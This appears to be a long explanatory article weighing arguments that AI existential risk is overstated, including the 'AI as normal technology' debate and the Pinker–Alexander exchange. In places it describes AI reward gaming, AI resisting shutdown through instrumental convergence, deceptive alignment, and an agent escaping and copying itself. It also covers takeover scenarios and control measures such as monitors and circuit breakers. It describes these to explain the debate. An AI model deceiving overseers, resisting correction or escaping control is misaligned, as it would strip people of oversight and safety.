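# Arguments that AI existential risk is overstated and that its advocates are a small fringe group

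## The case for catastrophic AI risk and what its critics deny

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that AI systems will cause human extinction, or will permanently and severely reduce humanity's power over its own future. Some of the researchers who build the most capable systems take this risk seriously enough to estimate its probability. Many other scientists and commentators think they exaggerate it. Some critics also claim that only a small and unrepresentative group believes in the danger. This claim needs a separate answer, because the number of people who believe in a danger doesn't determine whether it is real.

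### What "existential" covers

People on both sides use one word for very different outcomes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes three. In extinction, every human dies. In irreversible collapse, people survive but can never restore the capacity for a viable civilisation. In permanent disempowerment, humanity loses meaningful influence over the course of civilisation and any realistic way to regain it, though people might still live in comfort. Disempowerment could happen without any disaster, if institutions gradually handed decisions to machines until nobody could take them back.

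All three are existential because humanity never recovers. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) puts the threshold for a catastrophic risk at roughly several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order, and treats existential risk as a subset. An engineered pandemic that killed fifty million people would be catastrophic, but it would not be existential if the survivors rebuilt.

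Few writers keep to such distinctions. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) found that the critic Joy Buolamwini moves between weapons and structural violence, and that the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio uses "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" as synonyms. The paper proposes keeping "existential" for extinction alone. That would leave out permanent disempowerment, which needs a different argument. Extinction is hard to bring about because people live all over the planet, and some might adapt even after an unprecedented disaster.

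Estimates of the risk are also loosely defined. Researchers use the slang term p(doom) for a person's own estimate of the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern AI, is often quoted as giving a figure of 10–20%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported this as the chance of human extinction, while Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, reported it as the odds of an AI-driven catastrophe. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, told Axios there is a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which is even vaguer.

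### The argument in three steps

Katja Grace, who doubts parts of the argument, wrote its best-known outline. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) sets out the case as she had heard it in many conversations with worried researchers, then lists its gaps. She uses "superhuman" to mean somewhat more capable than the most capable human.

1. If people build superhuman AI systems, those systems will probably be goal-directed.
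2. Goal-directed superhuman systems will probably aim at outcomes that are terrible for people.
3. If most such systems have bad goals, they will very likely be able to take control of the future, and the future will be bad.

A goal-directed system pursues an outcome and finds another route when the first is blocked. Such systems are valuable because users can give them an objective and leave the planning to them. Machine learning, which repeatedly adjusts a system until it scores well, might also produce goal-seeking that no developer asked for. A system with contradictory preferences works against itself, which creates some pressure towards consistency. Researchers call this a "coherence argument".

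The commercial reason looks stronger now than when Grace wrote in August 2022. The familiar systems then turned a prompt into a text or a picture and stopped. *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, by the computer scientist Cal Newport, describes the AI agents that developers now sell. An ordinary program sends a language model a goal and the current situation, carries out the step the model returns, and repeats. Millions of programmers use such agents every day. It is less clear that this loop amounts to a goal in the sense the argument needs because, as Grace objects, a system can push towards a result without any drive to control everything else.

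The argument that AI systems could acquire bad goals starts from alignment, the task of making a system pursue what its developers or users intend. A system that pursues something else is misaligned. This can happen when developers specify the goal badly. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) describes an agent that developers rewarded for points in a racing game, and which learned to drive in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. A system can also learn the wrong goal when developers reward the right thing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

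Neither agent hurt anybody, so the argument needs a reason why a slightly wrong goal would be deadly in a superhuman system. The usual reason is the instrumental convergence thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom helped popularize. According to this thesis, a system can reach almost any final goal more easily if it keeps running, keeps its goal unchanged and gathers resources. People who try to correct it or switch it off then become obstacles. None of this requires malice or consciousness. But the thesis describes an incentive, and Sienicki and Sienicki rightly add that this doesn't mean every capable system must seek power.

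Control could pass to AI systems quickly or slowly. In the fast scenario, AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research even better. The computer scientist I. J. Good predicted in 1965 that this process, called recursive self-improvement, would cause an "intelligence explosion". The result would be superintelligence, AI that clearly outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. In the slow scenario, AI systems gain money and influence year after year because they are better than people at getting them.

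Either route ends in loss of control, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* defines as AI systems operating outside human control with no clear path to regaining it. People might cede control passively, or the systems might actively undermine it. A takeover, in which AI systems gain decisive power over humanity against its will, is an example of the second. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three conditions for active loss of control: the systems must be able to undermine control, they must tend to do so, and people must deploy them where they have the opportunity. The last condition depends on human choices, and Grace's outline covers it only briefly.

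Each step depends on the ones before it, so the probabilities multiply. Someone who gives each of the three steps a 50% chance gets 12.5% for the conclusion. At 90% per step the result is 73%, and at 10% it is 0.1%. People can therefore accept the argument's structure and still differ by a factor of several hundred on how likely its conclusion is. Grace herself called existential risk from AI "a reasonable concern" but could not see how anyone would come to think it overwhelmingly likely.

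Refuting these steps would not address every worry. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, published in 2024 by Grace's research group, AI Impacts, gives nine other arguments, including that AI will speed up the invention of other dangerous technologies and make them available to more people. Swoboda and colleagues cite a small demonstration in which researchers got an AI system for designing medicines to generate thousands of potential chemical weapons.

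### Four ways to disagree

A critic who calls the risk overstated may mean that it is impossible, very unlikely, too distant to act on, or real but less important than other harms. These claims need different evidence, and some contradict each other, since a distant danger is still possible.

Hardly anyone claims that no AI could ever pose an existential risk. *Ten counter-arguments that AI is (not) an existential risk (for now)*, written by an AI researcher who wants development to continue, calls it "rather silly" to think that sufficiently powerful AI could never pose such a risk. Claims of impossibility are usually about a particular AI design. Brookings quotes a 2023 paper in which Jacob Browning and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, argued that a system trained on language alone would never approximate human intelligence. Even if true, that claim settles little about current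 systems, because developers now also train models by trial and error on problems with checkable answers.

Critics can more comfortably argue that AI extinction is improbable. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, considers the chance of complete extinction too low to be worth discussing, though he thinks AI-assisted attacks on infrastructure and biological risks are worth debating. Axios compares the laboratories' figures to a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft ends in catastrophe. Passengers would not accept that risk, or even a risk of one in a hundred. To justify ignoring the risk from AI, a sceptic has to defend a very small number, which takes about as much confidence in their forecast as defending a high one.

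The claim that general intelligence is far off can become outdated. In July 2025 Brookings judged it remote and said there was no evidence that AI agents were close to doing AI research, even at a technician's level. It also repeated a remark attributed to the AI researcher Andrew Ng, that worrying about existential risk is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. By September 2026 even Lambert, who expects the returns from self-improvement to disappoint, was writing about AI agents assisting research and models with superhuman skill at mathematics and software engineering. Even if general intelligence is far off, waiting is justified only if alignment can be solved before it arrives, and nobody knows how long alignment will take.

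The fourth claim is about priorities. Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch, whom Swoboda and colleagues cite, wants attention on known harms such as misinformation, biased outputs and the loss of privacy. No estimate of p(doom) refutes this by itself, because a person could think extinction is a real possibility and still believe that regulators can do more good elsewhere.

### Three meanings of "small fringe group"

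The term "fringe" is just as ambiguous. It can mean that believers are few, that they come from a narrow social circle, or that expert opinion is against them. A dozen seismologists who warn of a dangerous fault are few and probably all know each other, but that doesn't put them outside expert opinion.

Whether believers in catastrophic AI risk are few depends on where one counts. Lichtenberg reports that in July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, including co-founders of Anthropic and the chief scientist of OpenAI, signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. That number is large for a fringe group, although signing the letter does not show how likely someone thinks an AI catastrophe is.

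David Sacks, a venture capitalist and adviser to President Trump, argues that the advocates are a narrow group. Fortune (2025) reported that he described a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of billionaires from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good by evidence and calculation. Sacks relied on the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has documented hundreds of groups that favour strict regulation or a moratorium and traces much of their money to a small circle. Lambert's criticism is milder. He writes that staff at the leading laboratories operate with "a religious energy" and lose touch with outsiders. He also thinks a substantial group of them share the fear, so his complaint is much more about insularity than numbers.

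Whether a view is fringe among experts bears more on whether the danger is real than any other sense of "fringe". It is also the hardest to establish, because the people who know the newest systems best work for the companies that sell them, so surveys of researchers outside those companies are useful.

### From an open letter to a resignation

Worry about machines surpassing their makers is decades old, but it became a public controversy in 2023. That March, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit focused on the dangers of powerful technologies, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause their largest experiments. Two months later, hundreds of prominent people signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that called for making the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Hinton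 left Google that month to speak freely. Within days of the extinction statement, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told a reporter that the existential threat might be "overblown", according to The Star's *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus* (2023).

Governments discussed catastrophic AI risk at summits in 2023 and 2024 but largely dropped the subject at the Paris summit in 2025, while those warning of the risk grew louder. In April 2025 a group of forecasters published "AI 2027", a detailed scenario in which AI agents speed up AI research until the resulting systems escape human control. Later that year Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published the best-seller *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *The A.I. Prompt That Could End the World*, a New York Times opinion piece, complained that the book relied on philosophy and "sensationalist fables" but found the laboratory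 evidence about existing systems just as frightening.

Jacob Coxon, 27, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after three years there and at OpenAI working on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to self-improving superintelligence. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate given the competitive pressure, without calling it fake. He said that researchers who see the hazards carry on because they expect a rival to move faster if they stop.

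Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10% and wrote that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. TechSpot reported that he also said the risk from current models is low, and that he fears what recursive self-improvement might produce. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reported that Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who had long expected a gradual and manageable transition, now saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

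Critics suspected the warning was marketing, since Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before any of his equity vested, which answers the charge against him but not against the colleagues who stayed. The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* quotes Emil Michael, the US Defense Department's chief technology officer, dismissing the warning as a "doom loop". Sacks wanted the share sale halted until someone had investigated the claims.

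Coxon's post passed 150 million views; a similar resignation post by OpenAI's Jan Leike in 2024 had drawn 6.1 million. Lichtenberg attributes some of the difference to public anger about data centres, and some to an "availability cascade", in which a belief seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. The replies from senior staff make it hard to maintain that only outsiders believe extinction is likely, though the post's reach is not evidence that the belief is true.

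The sceptics make different arguments. Marcus takes cyberattacks and disinformation seriously but told Business Insider that he knew of no realistic scenario in which AI kills all humans, which is a claim about probability. Lambert agrees with him. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute calls the loss-of-control story very unlikely and a distraction. LeCun argues that general intelligence is years, maybe decades, away. Newport comes closest to calling the risk impossible, but only for agents built on language models, which he does not believe can become superintelligent on their own. He still wants the companies to stop making the most reckless kind. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru and Nick Clegg, formerly of Meta, put present harms first, and Sacks mainly objects to who is funding the alarm.

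## The view that AI is an ordinary technology that spreads slowly

Most of these sceptics dispute a single step in the case for existential risk, but Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and his colleague Sayash Kapoor offer a rival account of how AI changes the world. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed economies over decades. They call AI a tool that people can and should keep under control, and they think this requires neither drastic laws nor a technical breakthrough. The essay appeared in April 2025, two weeks after "AI 2027", and the two have since represented opposing views in public debate about whether AI will change the world slowly or quickly.

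Narayanan and Kapoor think AI's capabilities will probably keep growing indefinitely. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published that September, they add that neither a disappointing model nor a new breakthrough should change anyone's mind about their thesis, because it concerns what happens after a capability exists. They can therefore accept much of the news about AI progress that would count against the views of a sceptic like LeCun.

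### From method to changed workplace

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish four steps that people often treat as one. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model, and developers turn it into products. Individuals and firms then decide whether to use the products, and eventually organisations, laws and customs adjust. Each step has its own measure and obstacles. Narayanan's World Bank slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, present them roughly as follows.

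| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it down |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Methods | Large language models | Benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems) | Researchers herding around the same ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | Trials of how much the product helps its users | The gap between being capable and being reliable |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning curves and safety |
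| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

Success at one stage is weak evidence about the next. OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top tenth of candidates on the American bar exam. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the exam mostly tests how well people recall and apply memorised information, while the most important legal work, such as preparing a filing, has no single right answer to grade against. They think that, in general, the easier a task is to grade, the less it tends to resemble professional work.

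Progress is slowest where mistakes can cause serious harm. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, reached superhuman strength at chess after only hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software allowed more driving and more driving produced better data. That loop took more than two decades because developers couldn't let unsafe cars learn by crashing.

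Narayanan and Kapoor use an example from hospitals to show what happens when developers rely on their own tests. The software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal testing but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly relied on diagnoses that doctors had already made. Failures like this make institutions cautious. Of about 50 kinds of software that predict people's behaviour or outcomes, such as criminal risk scores, most still use simple statistical techniques that are decades old.

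Their historical model is the electrification of factories. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station, electricity hardly showed up in the productivity statistics. Factory owners who electrified gained little until they redesigned the whole layout around the production line, gave workers more autonomy, and changed how they hired and trained people. They could only learn how to do this by experimenting, across many industries.

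Narayanan and Kapoor see the same lag in AI. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but this use took up only between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. Those figures are too old to describe 2026, though some observers still see the pattern. In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, Vinsel (2026) told a meeting of historians that people are adopting these tools "in the most normal way imaginable". Narayanan also notes in his slides that Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. The profession is now projected to grow for decades.

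Many economists are more concerned about the pace. The law firm CMS's *'We Must Act Now'* (2026) describes a July 2026 statement in which more than 200 economists, AI researchers, executives and Nobel laureates warned of a transformation that could be larger than the Industrial Revolution and happen far faster. They called for preparation and claimed only that such a transformation was possible. Still, it is hard to present slow diffusion as the settled view among economists.

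### Power instead of intelligence

A technology could spread slowly and still cause a catastrophe if nobody could control it once it was powerful enough. Narayanan and Kapoor begin their response by arguing that "intelligence" is too poorly defined to compare species or machines on a single scale. They argue that humanity's future depends instead on power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. People today differ little in biology from their distant ancestors, but they can alter the planet's climate because they have more knowledge and better tools. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as another tool that adds to human power.

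On this account, growing capabilities first give AI systems more power, and that power then leads to a loss of control. People who fear superintelligence tend to think that nobody can prevent the first step, so they hope alignment will make powerful systems harmless. Narayanan and Kapoor want to prevent the first step by keeping AI systems from acquiring dangerous amounts of power, without limiting how capable the systems become.

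Narayanan and Kapoor also deny that AI can be more intelligent, in any useful sense, than people using AI. Chess is an exception because computing speed decides the game and a human partner can hardly do better than defer to the machine. They expect few real-world tasks to be like chess. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests or at forecasting geopolitical events, particularly when the forecasters work in teams with simple automated tools.

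Scott Alexander, who co-wrote "AI 2027", objected that evolution never selected humans for accurate forecasting, so there is no reason to think they are near the limit of forecasting accuracy. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that they always meant humans using their tools, so better AI improves human forecasting as well as AI forecasting.

That reply only works if the person contributes something. The blogger theahura (2026) argues in *AI is not a normal technology* that the whole dispute depends on whether AI can learn everything people can do, including managing other AI systems. Companies can already pay people to record themselves doing a task and train the next model on the recordings. If this works for every task, then in most work, as in chess, a person with an AI system will be no stronger than the system alone.

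The distinction between intelligence and power survives this objection, but it is less reassuring than it first seems. An extremely capable system with no access to money, machinery or networks can't do much, but whether it stays that way depends on the people around it, who have reasons to give it access. Narayanan was still making the distinction in October 2026, when The Ezra Klein Show titled an episode *Intelligence Isn’t Power* (2026).

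### Supervision as the work of the future

Narayanan and Kapoor expect control to stay mainly with people and organisations, and a growing share of jobs to consist of exercising it. Most work before the Industrial Revolution was manual labour. Factory workers now spend much of their time monitoring machines, programming them and dealing with breakdowns. They predict a similar change for office work, in which people specify what they want from AI systems and check the results.

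To control AI, Narayanan and Kapoor prefer methods from older fields of engineering to having a person approve every action. Such approval tends to become a formality, or else a less careful competitor drops it and outcompetes those who keep it. Auditors can examine a system before and during its use, and a circuit breaker can halt it automatically when it crosses a safety threshold. Under the principle of least privilege, from computer security, a system gets only the access its task requires. Designers can also make its actions reversible, and simpler, more reliable AI systems can monitor a more capable one. Narayanan and Kapoor think that businesses will mostly adopt these controls for their own benefit, since poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be worth using, and that regulation should do the rest.

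Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to the "paperclip maximizer", a thought experiment about an AI system whose only goal is to make paperclips. Because power would help it do so, the system takes over the world's resources and turns everything people need to survive into paperclips. Narayanan and Kapoor ask how anyone would come to give such a system power. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from the shop as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. They argue that a system has to perform well in minor jobs before anyone trusts it with major ones, and that one that takes instructions too literally would fail long before it controlled anything important.

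This is a good argument against the danger of a machine that takes instructions too literally. It is much weaker against a machine that understands what people want and behaves accordingly until it no longer has to, which researchers call deceptive alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some degree of deception, and call it "a mere engineering problem, albeit an important one". Developers can indeed inspect a model's internals, use other AI systems to detect deception, and put further safeguards outside the model. But relying on these measures means predicting that detection will keep up with deception as models improve. The comparison with electricity doesn't support that prediction, because a generator has no reason to deceive its inspectors.

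### Accidents, arms races, misuse and misalignment

Narayanan and Kapoor give the companies that build and use AI the main responsibility for accidents. They name several ways this could go wrong. The competitive benefits of AI might be so large that the usual incentives for safety fail. A company might be so dominant that its mistakes do enormous damage before it suffers in the market, for example if one AI agent ran nearly every consumer device and destroyed people's data. An agent might also escape the control of an inconspicuous user and copy itself, which they discuss under misalignment.

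"AI as Normal Technology" defines an arms race as competitors deploying increasingly powerful AI with inadequate oversight, and treats it as an old problem with known remedies. Steamboat operators, meatpackers and mining companies all cut corners on safety while other people suffered the consequences, and the races ended when regulators made the companies bear them. Among developers of self-driving cars, the cautious Waymo pulled ahead. Cruise, which was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit.

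Social media went differently. TikTok pushed its rivals towards feeds driven more by recommendation algorithms, and regulators were slow to act, partly because it is hard to trace a social harm to a product. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that some uses of AI will resemble social media more than cars. They see less danger of a race between countries, since a government that tolerates unsafe AI mainly hurts its own population. They compare this to nuclear power, which, unlike nuclear weapons, never had an arms race. But they exclude military AI from the essay because it involves classified capabilities and needs its own analysis. That leaves a large gap in any argument about existential risk, as armed forces are under the greatest pressure to hand decisions to AI before an opponent does.

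On misuse, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a model often lacks the context to determine whether a request is harmful. A criminal who wants to trick an employee into revealing a password might ask for a summary of the employee's public posts and then for a persuasive email. A marketing department could make the same requests. Training a model to refuse would therefore block honest users or miss dishonest ones. They would put the main defences at the target of the attack, in email filters, browser warnings and staff training. They would screen purchases of dangerous materials to guard against biological weapons. They also want defenders to have powerful AI, so that they can find weaknesses in their own systems before attackers do.

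They consider catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the four risks. They call a risk speculative when the true risk may turn out to be zero and research could show it. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled whether it would. Nuclear war is not speculative in this sense, because no amount of observation now will reveal whether it is going to happen.

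Narayanan and Kapoor refuse to put a number on the risk, and they don't claim that it is zero or even small. An insurer can price car accidents from past cases and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules, but forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither, and Narayanan and Kapoor note that their estimates can differ by orders of magnitude. This is a fair criticism of p(doom), but it also removes the sceptic's grounds for calling the probability negligible. The asteroid comparison doesn't help the sceptic much either. Astronomers facing a speculative 2% chance of impact kept measuring until they had an answer, whereas rapid AI development could leave too little time to do the same.

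### Resilience or restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude from this that policy should aim for resilience, the ability to absorb a shock, limit the damage and keep functioning. They contrast it with nonproliferation, their term for limiting who can obtain powerful AI. Examples are export controls on hardware, licences for building models, and bans on open-weight models, which developers publish for others to run and modify.

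They doubt that governments could enforce nonproliferation. Many organisations already know how to build capable models, and governments would need ever more intrusive surveillance to catch them as costs fall. They also think successful nonproliferation would be dangerous. If most software relied on a handful of models, one flaw would expose all of it at once, as happened in the 2000s when worms spread through computers running Microsoft Windows. A world that relied on keeping AI scarce would also be badly prepared for a leaked or stolen model.

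Many of their proposals should appeal to people on both sides. They want early warning systems, mandatory incident reporting, whistleblower protection and more research on risks. A review on the legal site Jotwell adds that their argument doesn't weaken the case for laws against present harms such as deepfakes.

The conflict is over open models and wide access to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that these would help if AI is normal technology, but might make a superintelligent system harder to control if it isn't. They recommend going ahead cautiously while being ready to change course. This is sensible for many policies, but less so for the release of a powerful open model, because a government that changes its mind can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

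### Why slow adoption may not be enough

Narayanan and Kapoor make one claim about economics and another about safety. They note in their guide that the arguments for the two barely overlap, so a reader can accept one claim without the other. Slow adoption by hospitals and law firms supports the economic claim much more than the safety claim, because the scenario that alarms people like Coxon and Hubinger begins inside the AI companies.

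As soon as an AI company's newest model works, its engineers can use it to write code and run experiments for the next one, even if no one else has adopted it. AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind "AI 2027", bases its reply to the slow-spread view on this point. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that AI will enter a loop of recursive self-improvement within two to ten years, and that the resulting models will be so capable that claims about what AI can't do will be irrelevant. Something like this may have started. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cites an estimate by the evaluator METR that Anthropic's models now improve about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI helps with coding.

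Narayanan and Kapoor answer that many limits on AI's power lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. A clinical trial takes years however clever the drug's designer is. This argument is convincing for medicine and other work that depends on slow experiments or the consent of institutions, but less so for tasks a system can do entirely on a computer, such as finding weaknesses in software. Wide adoption is also irrelevant if the danger comes from a single system. The essay's own example of an agent that escapes and copies itself requires only one careless user.

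The argument about ordinary tests assumes that organisations will give AI systems more responsibility slowly and stop using the ones that misbehave. Competition is a problem for this assumption, because companies that believe a rival is about to overtake them have a reason to shorten the trial period. Coxon described researchers who carry on for this reason. The essay's successful examples come from industries where a crash is visible and regulators can withdraw a licence. Both conditions are weaker when an AI company uses a model for its own research. Narayanan and Kapoor say that adoption could move faster than regulators, though in April 2025 they had seen no example of this in consequential tasks.

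Another reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, accepts that AI may spread slowly but denies that this makes it a normal technology. It describes Narayanan and Kapoor as reasoning from gradual impacts to continuity with past technologies, and from there to the conclusion that AI is normal. The impacts may be gradual, but a technology can arrive gradually and still require breakthroughs to control. The essay concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to the truth about the labour market of 2035, but considers that the wrong question.

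Gradual diffusion also does not prevent people from slowly handing decisions to AI systems until they are permanently disempowered, and it may be how this happens. Narayanan and Kapoor worry about related harms, including inequality, mass surveillance and the concentration of power, but judge them unlikely to become existential. Their reason must be that people will keep supervising the systems they rely on. But they also describe a permanent temptation to remove the supervisors for efficiency, and expect the resulting safety problems to limit it.

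Some critics object mainly to the word "normal". Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025) calls AI far more unknowable than electricity or the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor accept much of this. They write in the guide that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world, and that powerful technologies have always had social effects that nobody predicted.

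### What the authors have conceded since

In a footnote to their 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor make their most important concession, that their whole thesis might be wrong and that this is more likely if someone achieves recursive self-improvement. They add elsewhere in the guide that if they are wrong, they will probably be entirely wrong. They also retract their smaller claim that the feeling that AI is arriving unusually fast is a cognitive bias. They now think people have a real reason to feel this way, because new capabilities reach users instantly and people constantly have to decide whether to adopt them. They did not change their position on safety, and wrote that controlling AI without solving alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

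Two months later, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement with three of the people who wrote "AI 2027". *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* defines "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt, work autonomously and coordinate at least as well as top humans. Both sides agree that AI is a normal technology until strong AGI arrives, and that strong AGI would not be normal if it arrived within the next decade. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view would then have failed or stopped being useful. Their thesis had previously lacked a result that would count against it. They don't expect strong AGI that soon, because they think such a system would have to learn from long experience in the real world and couldn't be developed in a laboratory alone.

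The signatories also agree that alignment is unsolved and that AI systems will continue to be misaligned in ways that tests often fail to detect. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a dangerous system would fail its tests before anyone gave it power. The signatories recommend treating every system as possibly misaligned and never giving it enough power to cause a catastrophe. They oppose letting current AI control nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that such limits will keep working as AI improves. Their co-authors expect the limits to fail once AI becomes superhuman, so they think solving alignment is essential.

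Both sides also warn that rapid, secret improvement of AI could be catastrophic. The original essay treated the speed of research as not directly relevant to AI's impacts, since benefits and risks come mainly from deployment. That view is hard to reconcile with asking governments to watch for a secret intelligence explosion.

In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that their framework would hold even if AI began to improve itself. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July keynote to machine learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) called the framework correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, and gave recursive self-improvement as the example. He added that he was not very worried about the prospect and that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. This claim is narrower than the 2025 one, and the dispute with "AI 2027" now depends largely on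 whether the discontinuity is coming.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) have since set out to test this view. In November, they announced a research organisation called STABL in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but maintain that human institutions will determine how fast society changes. They call resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks. They also see a widening gap between AI's rapid progress on tasks with checkable answers and its progress on open-ended ones. In their first trials, they asked leading AI agents to do open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. They plan to repeat these trials regularly as the models improve.

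## The view that intelligence has limits and brings no wish for power

Narayanan and Kapoor rely on people and institutions to keep power away from capable machines, while Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard University, argues from the nature of intelligence. He doubts that intelligence can give a machine the unstoppable power that AI catastrophe scenarios require, and he sees no reason why an intelligent machine would want to rule anyone.

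Pinker expressed these doubts in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, and they led to a public quarrel in autumn 2026. On 20 September, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, tired of hearing people like himself called paranoid, challenged Pinker to a debate. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), calling debates with an audience vote a spectator sport, and put his arguments in writing instead. He apologised for any offence but still called most "doomer" scenarios preposterous. Alexander replied on 6 October with *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026), and Pinker answered on 23 November with a long essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026).

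### Intelligence as a mechanism

Pinker first argues that people who fear superintelligence treat intelligence as a quantity of power. They place animals, dull humans, clever humans and AI on a single rising scale, and extend it to a machine that knows everything. Pinker thinks no such scale exists. He sees an intelligent system as a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly. He also thinks it is limited by what is known about the world, and that only observation and experiment can add to that knowledge.

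This view fits Pinker's background. New Savanna's *Steven Pinker and Scott Aaronson debate the nature of intelligence and superintelligence* (2022), a blog post sympathetic to Pinker, connects it with his research on regular and irregular verbs. On his theory, English speakers produce "walked" by applying a rule but retrieve "went" from memory, so even the past tense takes two different processes. Someone who studies the mind at this level of detail will want to know what a "smarter" machine is smarter at. Robbins (2026) asks Alexander this question in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satirical verdict on the exchange, and credits Pinker with seeing intelligence as a mechanism instead of an elixir.

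Alexander replies that his argument needs only the ordinary sense of "intelligent", in which GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and models will at some point pass humans. He accepts that progress will level off eventually, but he knows of no good argument that it will do so at any particular point, such as just below human ability. He also reminds Pinker of earlier doubts about language models that later models proved wrong.

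Pinker is right that no machine will be omniscient, which counts against the more extravagant scenarios but doesn't show that machines will stay below the human level. If intelligence is a collection of mechanisms, the human mind is one too, and it was good enough to give people control over every other large animal. Engineers could build one with more or better parts. To overpower people, a machine would only have to surpass them in whatever abilities decide the conflict.

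### Whether abilities rise together

Alexander also defends treating intelligence as a single quantity, at least as a useful approximation. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on the others. Psychologists summarise this pattern with a statistical factor called *g*, the basis of IQ tests, and Alexander notes that Pinker has himself written well about it. Alexander cites studies that found a similar general factor in rats and primates, and something like it in birds. He suggests that the factor may depend on little more than the number of neurons.

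He then extends the pattern to AI. The models that translate best also write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, often without specific training in either. Richard Hanania, a political commentator who also doubts the case for AI doom, had raised a possible objection in an email exchange with Pinker, which Hanania published as *pinker on alignment and intelligence*. He suggested that arguments over *g* had primed people to see intelligence as one linear scale running across species and even machines.

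Comparing generations of AI models provides weaker evidence that intelligence is a single quantity than it seems to. Developers trained each new generation with more computing power, more data and better methods, so every skill that benefits from these would improve over time. Cars have become faster, safer and more economical over the past century, but this doesn't show that a general factor of car quality exists. IQ research is different because it compares members of one species at the same time.

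Alexander's argument doesn't depend on intelligence being a single quantity, however. If extra computing power and data improve nearly every skill, then the next model will probably be better at nearly everything, whatever the reason. Developers can't safely test some of the most dangerous abilities, such as winning a real conflict with a government, but a general rise in ability is a reason to expect those abilities to grow too.

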